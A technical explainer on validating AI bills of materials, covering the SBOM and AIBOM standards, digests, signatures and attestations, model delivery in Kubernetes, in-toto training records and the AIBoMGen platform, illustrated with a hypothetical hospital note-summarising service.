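# Validating AI bills of materials: artifact integrity, trust assertions and enforcement at runtime

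## What an AI bill of materials is, and what there is to validate

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, code and outside services that make up an AI system, with claims about where each came from. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list that software producers supply so that customers can see what a product contains without taking it apart. Validating an AIBOM involves two quite different tasks, first checking the list itself and then checking the system against it.

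In *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies describe an SBOM as "a nested inventory". Software consists of components, which may have components of their own. For each component, the SBOM's author gives the name, version, producer, licence and at least one identifier that a program can look up. SBOMs are mainly used to respond to vulnerabilities. When a researcher reports a flaw in a compression library, for example, an operator can search its SBOMs for that library and, if none of them lists it, conclude that its software is unaffected. That conclusion may be wrong if the SBOMs leave components out, so the agencies ask authors to include the dependencies of dependencies too.

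### Why a list of code packages is not enough

SBOM tools find components by reading package metadata, build files, source code or compiled programs. This finds most of what matters in an ordinary web application, but in an AI system it finds the libraries that load the model and misses the model itself. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced and that determine how the model responds, are stored in data files. Someone could replace them with a different model's weights, and every package name and version in the SBOM would still be correct. CISA's guidance permits this gap because an SBOM "may exclude non-code files", and the agencies acknowledge that their minimum elements may not cover every component of an AI system.

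Weights are the most obvious of several omissions. Training datasets shaped the model but are usually not on the machine that runs it. A retrieval dataset is used while the system runs, because the system searches it for passages to give the model. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that adjusts an existing model to a task. Prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request, are plain text in a configuration file or a database. A hosted model, which the system reaches over the internet, leaves no files on the customer's side.

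*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) points out that these parts are also loosely coupled. Different organisations often hold them. If a developer leaves out a required code library, the program generally fails to build or crashes, but if a publisher names the wrong training dataset, the model loads and runs as before and nothing in normal operation exposes the error.

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) has to cover more than an ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM). Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue in *Driving AI Transparency* that an AIBOM must include or accompany a full SBOM, since AI is software, and must also list the models and datasets, including datasets for fine-tuning, evaluation and retrieval. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of national cybersecurity agencies, also treats its "SBOM for AI" as an addition to the ordinary SBOM, with voluntary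 entries such as the hash of the weights, the type of tokenizer and the external services a system calls. The terms "SBOM for AI", "ML-BOM" and "AIBOM" mean much the same thing. A model card is a different document, in which a publisher describes, mostly in prose, what a model is for and how well it performs. An AIBOM's author may draw on it.

### An example: a service that summarises hospital notes

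In a hypothetical example, a hospital runs a service that summarises clinicians' notes. The service is made of common kinds of parts.

| Component | What it does | Where the hospital gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Writes the summaries; 14 GB of open weights in several files | A public model hub |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the numbered pieces that the model takes as input | The same hub repository |
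| Adapter | Fits the base model to the hospital's style of note | The hospital's data team, which fine-tuned it |
| Serving image | Contains the server program and its code libraries | The hospital's build system |
| Retrieval dataset | Supplies clinical guidelines and local abbreviations | Hospital staff, who keep it up to date |
| Hosted model | Handles notes too long for the base model | An outside vendor, over the internet |
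| External tool | Looks up drug interactions when the model calls it | A second vendor, over the internet |

Seven billion parameters at two bytes each take up fourteen gigabytes, so the base model is fairly small by current standards. A conventional SBOM would describe the serving image well but might contain nothing about the other six rows. Yet a change to almost any of them could change a summary. With a different tokenizer, for instance, the model would receive different numbers for the same sentence, even though its weights were unchanged.

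### Digests, signatures and attestations

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, called a digest. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 hexadecimal characters whether the input is one word or a 14 GB model. Its digest for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and its digest for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If the hospital knows the right digest for a weights file, it can compute the digest of its own copy and compare the two. For a model in several files, it needs a manifest, a list of the files with the digest of each.

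All of this depends on where the expected digest came from. If it is stored in the same folder as the weights, an attacker who can replace the weights can also replace the digest, and the comparison will pass.

A digital signature deals with that problem. The signer has a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. The signer uses the private key to compute a short value, the signature, from the data, and anyone with the public key can check it. For example, if the publisher of the base model signs the manifest and someone later edits a single digest in it, the hospital's check fails.

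The hospital still has to know that the public key is the publisher's. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a key belongs to a particular party, such as "this key belongs to the publisher's release team until 1 March". Somebody at the hospital has to decide which authorities to believe. Those authorities, together with any keys the hospital accepts directly, are its trust root.

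An attestation is a signed, machine-readable claim about an artifact (a file or set of files, such as the weights), tied to that artifact by its digest. An example would be "we trained the weights with this digest on the dataset with that digest". A bare signature on the weights shows only that the holder of a key signed those bytes, whereas the attestation also records what the signer claims about them. The broader term, trust assertion, covers any claim that an identified party makes about an artifact and that someone else relies on, including an unsigned line in a model card. (Remote attestation is something more specific: a report, signed with a processor's own key, of which software the machine loaded.)

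None of this cryptography guarantees that a claim is true, because a publisher can sign a mistake or a lie and the signature will still verify. Safronov and colleagues, whose framework consists largely of signed claims, caution that "trusted" in their sense does not imply complete security.

### The route from training to memory

The hospital, like many organisations, runs its service on Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises programs across a cluster of machines. Four Kubernetes terms are relevant here.

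- A container image is a package that holds a program and the libraries it needs. It has a digest, so an operator can ask for one exact image.
- A pod is one or more running containers that Kubernetes places together on a machine, where they can share disk space.
- An init container does preparatory work. By the definition on the Kubernetes *Init Containers* page, it runs to completion before the pod's main containers start.
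- Admission control is the step at which the cluster accepts or rejects a request to run a pod, before it assigns the pod to a machine. The hospital might reject any pod whose serving image lacks a valid signature from its own build system.

It would be natural to suppose that a strict admission rule protects the model too. In the usual arrangement it does not. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, traces the path in KServe, a widely deployed model-serving platform to which he contributes code. The weights are not in the serving image. An init container downloads them when the pod starts, which is after admission control has made its decision. The pod's specification does include the address of the model, but nothing at the admission step observes the bytes that later arrive from that address. (Teams can instead package a model as a container image,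 which brings its digest within reach of admission control.)

Someone could tamper with the training data, training code or finished weights of the hospital's base model before the publisher computes the digests. The publisher would then sign the compromised model, and no later comparison against those digests would detect the tampering.

The publisher uploads the files to a hub. On Hugging Face, the best-known hub, a repository can hold weights, configuration, tokenizer files and documentation, and its owner can update them over time (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*). A label such as "main" therefore points to whatever was last uploaded by the owner or by someone who stole the owner's password. Even without an attack, two downloads from the same address a week apart can yield different models.

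Next, the hospital copies the files to its own storage so that the service does not depend on the hub. Anyone with write access to that storage can then swap the files, and an attacker who controls part of the network can tamper with them as the server downloads them. In Kliukovkin's analysis, the pod starts normally and serves weights that nobody has verified, whether the attacker compromised the storage bucket, redirected the hub label or tampered with the download.

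If the init container checks the digests against values from a source that the attacker cannot reach, it catches all three. But the files could still change between the check and the moment the server reads them, because they sit on a disk volume that the pod's containers share. Another container with write access could alter them, and so could an administrator with permission to run commands inside the pod. Also, if the server program crashes and Kubernetes restarts only the main container, the init container does not run again, and the server reloads whatever is on the disk. Kliukovkin's proposed design reduces this exposure by giving the server read-only access to the volume, and otherwise assumes that the machine and the other containers in the pod are trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable, though a hospital that rents its machines from someone else might not want to rely on it.

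Finally, the server reads the weights into memory, usually on a graphics processor, and applies the adapter. A digest of the files on disk is evidence only about those files, not about the weights in memory. Some servers can also load a new adapter without restarting, so the startup check doesn't run on it.

### Five questions inside "validation"

"Validation" can mean any of several checks, and a tool that reports "AIBOM valid" may have done only the easiest one. It helps to ask five questions separately.

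1. Is the bill well formed? A program can settle this alone, by confirming that the file parses and that the required fields are there. It is a low bar. Erfan and colleagues ran an open-source generator on Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads and analysed 97,940 of the resulting AIBOMs. Every one had all the required fields. Coverage of the model-card fields, such as limitations and evaluation results, averaged 19.5%. Even the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, since the required fields include the bill's own serial number and format version, which do not depend on what the model's publisher wrote, and the researchers had excluded any file that failed to parse.

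2. Are its claims true and complete? A signature on the bill does not help here. CISA and its partners separate the two matters for SBOMs: the author's signature gives assurance that the bill arrived as the author made it, while accuracy, coverage and completeness call for other measures. If the hospital's AIBOM omits the drug-interaction tool, the omission is invisible from inside the document. Someone has to compare the bill with the system, and for claims about training, with whatever evidence the publisher will provide.

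3. Do the bytes match? This is the comparison of digests, and it gives the firmest answer of the five, provided that the bill contains a digest. It may not. Under the G7 elements, an author without access to the model file should mark its hash as unknown. Falling back on the name is a poor substitute: Friedman and Leiserson warn that model names are not always unique and should not be the only means of identification. For the hosted model the hospital has no bytes to compare.

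4. Who vouches for it, and does their word still hold? The hospital needs to know whose key signed the manifest, whether that party has any standing to make the claim, and whether it has since withdrawn the claim or lost control of the key. Age matters even when nobody has withdrawn anything. As Kliukovkin observes, an attacker who controls storage can put back an older version of a model, with its genuine signature, and a verifier that looks only at the signer's identity will accept it. If the publisher replaced that version because of a defect, the hospital now has the defect again.

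5. Is this what is running now? An AIBOM describes what a system is built from, and Friedman and Leiserson concede that it cannot fully capture the system's state or behaviour at a given moment. Hospital staff may edit the retrieval dataset on any afternoon, and the vendor of the hosted model can change it overnight under the same name. Or suppose that the data team loads a new adapter into the live server for an hour's trial and forgets to take it out. The bill still parses, it was accurate when its author signed it, the files in storage match their digests and every signature is good. The summaries that clinicians read the next morning come from an adapter that is not on the bill.

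## Checking the bill of materials itself

The hospital can check most of a bill without touching the service it describes. It starts with quick tests on the document and ends with an inventory of the running system, which takes staff time and access to the machines. The checks follow this order because a program cannot look for missing digests in a file it cannot parse, and searching servers for components is of little use while the bill's cross-references are broken.

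### Checks on the document

The invented fragment below uses CycloneDX, one of the two widely used formats for bills of materials. It describes the base model and the adapter in the hospital's service, and omits fields such as the licence to save space. It contains a structural fault, a semantic fault and a fault of completeness.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": {
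    "component": {
      "type": "application",
      "bom-ref": "summariser",
      "name": "Note summariser"
    }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "ai-model",
      "bom-ref": "base-model",
      "name": "base-7b",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/base-7b@9f1c2e7ab04d5836e1f29c7db8a4506317ecd294",
      "hashes": [
        {
          "alg": "SHA-256",
          "content": "2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824"
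        }
      ]
    },
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "style-adapter",
      "name": "note-style-adapter",
      "version": "4"
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    {
      "ref": "summariser",
      "dependsOn": ["base-model", "style-adaptor"]
    }
  ]
}
```

The "bom-ref" is a label that other parts of the same document use to refer to a component. The "purl" is a package URL, a standard identifier that here gives the hub, owner, repository and exact revision.

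The first step is to parse the bill, which shows only that it is valid JSON, the text format it is written in. The fragment passes, but a bill copied from documentation may not. The *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (2026), from OWASP, the software-security foundation that develops CycloneDX, contains pseudocode. Its entry for the model Qwen-7B includes comments and lacks a comma, either of which stops a JSON parser. The hospital's parser should also reject repeated field names. If a component has two "hashes" fields, one program may keep the first and another the last, so the checker and the loader could use different digests.

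The next step is to check the bill against the format's schema, a machine-readable description of the fields the format allows and the values each may hold. CycloneDX has a fixed list of component types, and "ai-model" is not on it (the right value is "machine-learning-model"), so this check finds the structural fault. The hospital should use its own stored copy of the schema, because a bill can name a schema's web address, and a checker that fetches the schema from there lets the bill's author choose the rules it is checked against. CISA also advises organisations not to accept bills for new software in deprecated versions of a format.

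CycloneDX's schema requires only a type and a name for each component, so the hospital needs its own list of required fields and a rule for blanks. CISA and its partners ask authors to state whether a missing value is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. The hospital can look into an unknown value itself but has to ask the supplier about a withheld one. An empty string or "N/A" doesn't show which applies, so the checker should treat it as a failure.

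The checker next tests whether each identifier points to something that exists. It looks up the base model's repository and revision on the hub, and the adapter in the hospital's own registry. It should require a full revision number for anything from a hub because, as OWASP notes, a Hugging Face version can also be a tag or a branch, which the owner can move to a different revision. Even an exact revision may not be specific enough. OWASP's example is the repository Qwen3-8B-GGUF, which holds four versions of one model compressed to different degrees, each in its own file, so a bill has to identify the file as well as the repository. If the hub is down, the checker should record the check as incomplete rather than failed.

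The reference check finds the semantic fault. The dependency list refers to "style-adaptor", but the component is labelled "style-adapter". The schema allows any text there, and each half of the document is fine by itself. If the data team withdraws the adapter and someone searches for the services that depend on it, the search will miss the summariser. A checker should also look for duplicate labels and for violations of rules that span several fields. For instance, a CycloneDX 1.7 bill may attach a model card only to a machine-learning model, a rule that HexDocs' *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.ModelCard* reproduces in the documentation of a software library. Testing such rules directly is safer than assuming that the schema file enforces them.

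The last document check is for completeness, and it requires a digest for every component that consists of files. The adapter fails this check because it has no digest. Components without files, such as the hosted model, need an explicit exemption with a reason. Otherwise they will trigger the warning too, and staff will get used to ignoring it.

| Fault in the fragment | Kind | Check that finds it |
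|---|---|---|
| The type "ai-model" | Structural | Schema |
| The dependency "style-adaptor" | Semantic | References |
| No digest for the adapter | Completeness | Digests |

If the hospital corrects all three, the fragment passes every check above, provided that the repository exists, but its entry for the base model is still false. The digest in that entry is the SHA-256 digest of the word "hello". It has the 64 hexadecimal characters that a schema can require, but a schema checks only the form of a statement, so it can't distinguish a false bill from a true one with the same form. Someone with the weights could expose this falsehood in a minute by computing their digest. Exposing a false statement about the training data is much harder and usually requires evidence that the publisher recorded during training.

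### Comparing the bill with the deployment

Checking a bill of materials on its own cannot reveal components that its author left out. CISA and its partners suggest that organisations use binary analysis tools, which examine compiled programs, to detect components missing from an SBOM. These tools help with the serving image, but the hospital has to build an inventory of everything else from several places.

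| Part of the service | Where the hospital can observe it |
|---|---|
| Weights, tokenizer and adapter on disk | The files on the pod's volume, with a fresh digest of each |
| Adapters in memory | The server program's list of loaded adapters |
| Serving image | The image digest that Kubernetes reports for the running pod |
| Retrieval dataset | The database that the service queries, and its change log |
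| Prompts | The live configuration, which may differ from the copy in version control |
| Hosted model and external tool | Outbound addresses in the network logs |

The comparison should match files by digest first and then by name, since names repeat. It has to run in both directions. A component listed on the bill but missing from the deployment is usually a leftover, but an unlisted component in the deployment is more serious because nobody has checked it. The hospital may also find the same name with two digests, perhaps because an engineer edited the tokenizer's configuration to handle a drug name and the bill still has the publisher's digest.

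Some differences are legitimate. The CISA and G7 Cybersecurity Working Group elements both include a "generation context", which records whether the author produced the bill before, during or after the build. Anyone reading the comparison needs to know that a bill made from source code before the build will not match the finished image exactly. Training datasets will normally appear only on the bill.

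Another way to build the inventory is to watch the program run. *Operationalising artificial intelligence bills of materials for verifiable AI provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes software agents that list the installed packages before a job starts, then intercept library imports and model loading while it runs. This catches components that no package file declares. However, if the same tool also writes the bill, any component it cannot detect will be missing from both lists, and comparing them will not reveal the omission. The hospital should get at least part of its inventory from another source, such as network logs.

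### How CycloneDX and SPDX represent models and datasets

Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) defines version 1.7, the current CycloneDX standard. CycloneDX has been able to describe machine-learning models since version 1.5. The other widely used format is SPDX, which the Linux Foundation hosts. SPDX added AI and dataset profiles, each a set of fields for one kind of subject, with version 3.0 in 2024.

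| | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A component of type "machine-learning-model" | An "AIPackage" element |
| Dataset | A component of type "data" | A "DatasetPackage" element |
| Link from model to training data | A list of datasets inside the model card | A separate relationship, "trainedOn" |
| Limitations, metrics and similar | A model card attached to the component | Properties of the AI package |
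| Digest | A "hashes" list on the component | A "verifiedUsing" property on the element |

For a checker, the main difference between SPDX and CycloneDX is where they record connections. SPDX records that a model was trained on a dataset in a separate object that links the two. In CycloneDX, the model card either describes the dataset directly or refers to a data component by its label, so the reference check has to cover model cards as well as the list of dependencies.

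CycloneDX treats a whole model repository, including its weights, tokenizer and configuration, as a software package. OWASP recommends describing the individual files as components within that package when they matter separately. They do here, because the hospital cannot tell from a single package digest which of several weight files has changed.

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared its own set of 41 security-related fields with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6. It found strong overlap with SPDX on identity and evaluation results, but little with CycloneDX, which it described as centred on software components. That looks too harsh on CycloneDX. Version 1.6 already included model cards, and OWASP's March 2026 guide covers benchmarks, metrics, tokenizers and compressed versions of models. For the field most relevant to integrity, a digest for every file,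 the paper's comparison listed a counterpart in CycloneDX but none in SPDX, although SPDX can attach a digest to each file it lists. The paper's more useful finding is that neither format had a proper place for the rules a program should follow when loading a model, or for the results of security tests on the model.

So the hospital can work with either format, and CISA recommends accepting any that is widely used. But the hospital should specify the version, because the edition of SPDX that became an ISO standard in 2021 predates the AI profiles. A supplier could deliver a file that conforms to that edition but has no fields for describing a model.

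OWASP's *cyclonedx v2.0 coming soon* announces CycloneDX 2.0 for the autumn of 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. Each conclusion in a 2.0 document is to be recorded with its basis, including the method, the evidence, the degree of confidence and the party asserting it. A supplier and an independent auditor could then record conflicting conclusions in one document. A checker could see which claims have evidence behind them, though this would not establish that either conclusion is true. Existing bills will continue to work.

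### What the agencies ask for

The G7 group published its list of "minimum elements" for AI on 12 May 2026, and CISA and its partners revised the general list for software on 29 July 2026.

| | G7 elements for AI | CISA and partners' elements for software |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI systems, on top of an ordinary SBOM | All software, including AI |
| Digests | Value and algorithm for each model; value for each dataset | Value and algorithm for each component |
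| No access to the file | Author marks a model's hash as unknown | Author marks the hash as unknown |
| Signature | The author signs the bill | The author signs the bill |

The G7 list has seven clusters: metadata about the bill, properties of the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. CISA's list now includes digest and signature elements, which its 2021 version lacked. Both signature elements concern the bill and its author. Neither list has an element for a publisher's signature on the model itself, so a bill could satisfy both lists and still leave the hospital unable to tell whether the publisher vouches for the weights.

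The wording on digests can also cause confusion. CISA defines the hash as that of an "executable component artifact", and the G7 group reused the phrase for models. Its examples make clear that it means the weights, which are data and do not execute. For datasets, the G7 list has an element for the hash but none for the algorithm, so a verifier with a 64-character value has to guess which function produced it. The list also has no element for the dataset version. A hospital that writes these elements into a contract should add the two missing ones.

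Friedman and Leiserson argue that the G7 list cannot serve as a baseline. They count 48 fields, though the published lists add up to 50. They say a minimum should be a floor of clearly defined terms, whereas the G7 group calls its elements "not mandatory" and some of them are open-ended. They single out "security controls" and "model input-output properties", which may need considerable standards work before different organisations could fill them in consistently. They also criticise the agencies for not basing the list on broad input from industry and other users.

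The objection about voluntary status is weaker, because CISA and its partners also state that their elements create no new requirements, and a customer can make either list binding through a contract. The objection about definitions matters more to anyone writing a checker. A program can confirm that the "security controls" field is not empty, but it cannot determine whether the word "encryption" there describes an adequate control, a planned one or a guess. If the hospital makes every G7 field compulsory, it will probably receive a lot of text that passes the check but contains little useful information.

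Friedman and Leiserson's starting list is shorter, with nine fields for each dataset and nine for each model, covering identity, integrity, licence and source. They leave the country of origin and processing history of data for later work. They concede that very large datasets and shared folders of documents are difficult to hash. They also expect many commercial developers to treat training data as a trade secret, and in that case they want the gap recorded as a known unknown. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes the G7 list as likely to be adapted as AI develops.

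### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act does not require an AIBOM. Friedman and Leiserson explain that Annex IV of the Act requires technical documentation covering software components, training methods, datasets and where the data came from. The duty falls on providers of high-risk systems. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), finds some overlap between the G7 elements and this documentation, so a good AIBOM could supply part of it, though not necessarily all of it.

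Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026, or on 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028. Many guides still show the original dates, so the current consolidated text of the Act is a more reliable source for a provider's deadline.

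The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, in a common machine-readable format and covering at least the top-level dependencies. Under the Act's timetable, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the main obligations, including the SBOM, apply from 11 December 2027. The SBOM requirement does not mention model weights or training data, so a manufacturer could comply with an SBOM that leaves out the model.

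According to Morgan Lewis, makers of internet-capable and similar "cyber devices" have had to include an SBOM with their applications to the US Food and Drug Administration since March 2023, and the agency may refuse an application if the SBOM is deficient. If the hospital's drug-interaction vendor sells such a device, the vendor should already have an SBOM for it, which the hospital can request.

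### How well automated checking works

Radanliev and colleagues tested an automated AIBOM validator for trusted research environments, which are secure facilities where researchers analyse sensitive data such as patient records. They ran it on 25 AIBOM files, some synthetic and some real. It detected all the structural and semantic faults, including missing digests, invalid timestamps and wrong component types. Average analyst time per validation cycle fell from 110 minutes to 41.

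The article does not give the number of faulty files among the 25 or the rate of false alarms. Even if all 25 files were faulty and the system caught every one, its true miss rate could still be up to about 11% (at 95% confidence). The 69-minute saving is an average over an unstated number of analysts and cycles, and it covers dependency comparison and lookups of known vulnerabilities as well as validation.

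The validator printed in the article accepts any text as a component type, and the way it calls a Python library leaves date formats unchecked by default, so it would miss two kinds of fault that the study counts as detected. The article's template gives its model the type "ai-model", the same mistake as in the hospital's fragment. The printed validator accepts this type, but the official CycloneDX schema would reject it. The researchers have released a fuller toolkit, and the tests may have used stricter code than the article prints. Even so, the hospital should validate against the official schema as well as any schema of its own.

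The speed figures are easier to accept. Under a simulated load of 1,000 bills an hour, each with about 300 components, the median schema check took 47 milliseconds, and looking up vulnerabilities took an average of 2.3 seconds per bill. That is fast enough for the hospital to check the bill at every release and start-up.

Finding faults in a bill is different from producing an accurate one. In their survey, Erfan and colleagues measured how complete generated bills were, but a completed field can still be wrong. Radanliev and colleagues come closer to measuring accuracy with a test on 17 data-science workflows. Their system found 91.4% of the known vulnerabilities and missed the rest mainly because of undocumented dependencies and ambiguous version numbers. The test still measured vulnerability matching rather than the accuracy of the bill itself. They also cite 2024 research showing that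 ordinary SBOM generators often produce different lists from the same input, so at least some of those lists must be wrong.

Measuring an AIBOM generator's error rate requires a system whose components are already known. The hospital knows what its own service contains, so it can run a generator on that service and count the components that the tool misses, invents or misdescribes. Seven components are too few for a reliable percentage, but they are enough to show that a tool never lists adapters, or that it takes a dataset's name from a model card without checking it.

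### Replacing descriptions with tests

Nathanson and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory began with a descriptive AIBOM but gradually abandoned it. Their first pilot, Smurf, produced a schema with ten categories, from training data to ethical considerations. Many entries relied on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and completing the schema by hand took too much work to repeat at scale.

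The second pilot, OPAL, applied the schema to the laboratory's internal AI platform and to Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that the publisher had never released. The team concluded that fields should focus on verifiable information, with a source and a level of confidence for each answer, and that "undisclosed by publisher" should be an acceptable answer. It also recommended separate questions for developers, who control the training data, and for deployers, who control the servers. The hospital would know little about how its base model was trained, and might copy the model card if the form required an answer.

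The third pilot, the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework, replaced most of the description with tests. It has 41 fields, eight of them compulsory, including a digest for every file and a record of what happened when the loading rules ran. The team tried it on one model, a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B. The loader accepted an intact weights file but blocked a file in a format that can run hidden code when opened and a weights file in which the team had changed one byte.

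This is better evidence than a field that reads "integrity verified", because anyone with the files can repeat the test. But the demonstration is small, covering one model and two attacks that the team chose. Any correct digest comparison will catch a changed byte, so the result shows that the loader performed the comparison and acted on it.

The framework's behavioural tests are much less certain. One uses the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text to detect whether its training data included material that should not have been there. With 30 samples, the test scored 0.646 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.512 in the control run. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean items by mistake, it caught half of the contaminated ones. But the control run reached 27% at the same threshold, where guessing should give about 5%, which suggests that results from 30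 samples are noisy. Nathanson and colleagues recommend using such probes to decide what to investigate, not to accept or reject a model. If the hospital records a result like this in its AIBOM, it should include the number of samples and the control result beside the score.

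## Getting evidence for claims about training and data

A file of weights contains no record of the data that produced it. If the publisher of the hospital's base model lists its training datasets in the bill, the hospital might try to check the list by obtaining the same data and code, repeating the training and comparing digests. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) explains that this check can fail even when the publisher is honest, because two training runs with identical code and data can produce different weights. Retraining a large model would also cost far too much.

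Probing the finished model, as Nathanson and colleagues tried, does not work well either. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) concludes from earlier research that such probes, known as membership inference attacks, are too unreliable for audits.

In principle, a publisher could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation ran correctly without revealing the data. This takes too much computation to be practical for large models. Duddu and colleagues cite 72 seconds for a single pass through about 262,000 records with logistic regression, one of the simplest models. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes to verify one training iteration for an older image model, and a full run has thousands of iterations.

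That leaves evidence collected during training. A person or system has to observe the run and sign a record of its inputs and outputs.

### Recording the steps with in-toto

in-toto is an open-source framework for keeping such records. Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *in-toto*, designed it for ordinary software, where attackers had often tampered with files between one step of production and the next. The project owner signs a layout, which lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each step and the files that should pass between them. Whoever carries out a step then signs a link, a record of the files that went in (the materials) and the files that came out (the products), each with its digest.

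Suppose that the hospital's layout for its adapter has three steps. "Download" fetches the base model, "prepare" removes patients' names from a set of notes, and "fine-tune" trains the adapter. The layout's entry for "fine-tune" might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "fine-tune",
  "threshold": 1,
  "pubkeys": ["key-of-training-server"],
  "expected_materials": [
    ["MATCH", "train.jsonl", "WITH", "PRODUCTS", "FROM", "prepare"],
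    ["MATCH", "base/*", "WITH", "PRODUCTS", "FROM", "download"],
    ["ALLOW", "train.py"],
    ["ALLOW", "settings.json"],
    ["DISALLOW", "*"]
  ],
  "expected_products": [
    ["CREATE", "adapter.safetensors"],
    ["DISALLOW", "*"]
  ]
}
```

The training server's link for the same step, with shortened digests and only one of the base model's files, might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "fine-tune",
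  "command": ["python", "train.py", "settings.json"],
  "materials": {
    "train.jsonl": {"sha256": "7be1..."},
    "base/part-1": {"sha256": "c09a..."},
    "train.py": {"sha256": "51d4..."},
    "settings.json": {"sha256": "a6f0..."}
  },
  "products": {
    "adapter.safetensors": {"sha256": "e3f8..."}
  },
  "byproducts": {"return-value": 0}
}
```

A verifier needs the layout, the links and the project owner's public key.

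1. It checks the owner's signature on the layout, and the layout's expiry date.
2. For each step, it discards any link without a valid signature from a key that the layout allows for that step. If fewer links remain than the threshold, verification fails.
3. It applies the rules that join the steps. The MATCH rule for "train.jsonl" compares the file's digest in the "fine-tune" link with its digest in the "prepare" link. If someone swapped the file in between, the two differ and verification fails. DISALLOW rejects any file that no earlier rule covered.
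4. It runs the layout's inspections, which are commands for the verifier's own machine, such as unpacking an archive to look for extra files. Then it applies the rules again to the results.

A carelessly written layout leaves gaps in verification. The matching algorithm that Torres-Arias and colleagues print checks only the files that the link lists, so the rule for "train.jsonl" passes if the link omits that file. The hospital therefore also needs a rule that the file must be present, which later versions of the specification provide as REQUIRE. The paper's verification algorithm also never compares the recorded command with the expected one, so training settings should go in a file that the link lists, as they do here, rather than on the command line.

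Some work, such as correcting the notes by hand, can't be run as a single command. For such work, in-toto has a recording tool that takes digests of the materials before staff start and of the products when they finish.

Torres-Arias and colleagues examined 30 past attacks on software supply chains and estimated that their three deployments of in-toto could have addressed between 83% and 100% of such attacks. Those figures do not apply to training, partly because one of in-toto's defences works poorly there. For a sensitive step, the layout can set a threshold of two, which requires two parties to do the work independently and report the same result. This can work for compiling a program, where both parties can get identical files, but two training runs will generally produce different adapters. The hospital could still ask two people to observe one run.

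The larger difficulty is a dishonest signer. If the data team holds the training server's key, it can add a second file of notes, leave that file out of the link and sign, and every check will pass. Torres-Arias and colleagues treat a rogue participant as equivalent to a stolen key. The damage is limited to the steps that key can sign for, but the signer can invent anything about those steps. The *in-toto security self-assessment* from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts the project, cautions that the guarantees depend heavily on the practices of each deployment. For claims about training, the most important of those practices is keeping the signing key away from the people whose work it is used to sign for.

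### AIBoMGen: the platform as witness

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) applies that principle to a whole training service. The open-source prototype, from Ghent University and the research centre imec, trains the model on the developer's behalf and signs the record itself, so a customer has to trust the platform but not the developer.

The developer submits a dataset, a model and settings through a restricted interface, and cannot log in to the training machines or run code on them. A scheduler passes the job to a worker in an isolated container, which follows a fixed sequence of steps that no job can skip. The worker downloads the inputs, trains the model, computes a digest of every artifact and signs an in-toto link. It then generates a CycloneDX bill that refers to the link, signs the bill, and uploads everything to storage that only the platform can write to.

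The record covers the input files, settings such as the number of epochs (passes through the data) and batch size, the container image, computing resource use, and the outputs, including the model, its metrics and the logs. The bill also summarises known vulnerabilities that a scanner found in the worker's container image.

Anyone with these documents can send them to four verification endpoints.

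| Endpoint | What the verifier uploads | What the platform checks |
|---|---|---|
| Bill and link | The signed bill | The bill's schema and signature, and the link it refers to |
| Link alone | The link | Signatures, layout and rules |
| One file | The link and a file | The file's digest against the link |
| All stored files | The link | Digests of the platform's stored copies against the link |

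The last endpoint tests the copies in the platform's storage, so a hospital that had downloaded a model would need the one-file check for its own copy. It would be safer for the hospital to compute the digest and verify the signature itself with the platform's public key, because an attacker who controlled the platform could make the endpoints approve a forgery.

Generating the bill takes little time compared with training. Vandendriessche and colleagues ran training jobs of 5 to 100 epochs on a machine with a consumer graphics card. Training took between 13 and 231 seconds on average, and generating the bill took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds regardless of the number of epochs. That is about 3% of the shortest job and 0.2% of the longest. These tests varied only the number of epochs, but the time to compute a digest grows with file size. With a 15 GB language model, Chantasantitam and colleagues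 spent about 27 seconds computing digests.

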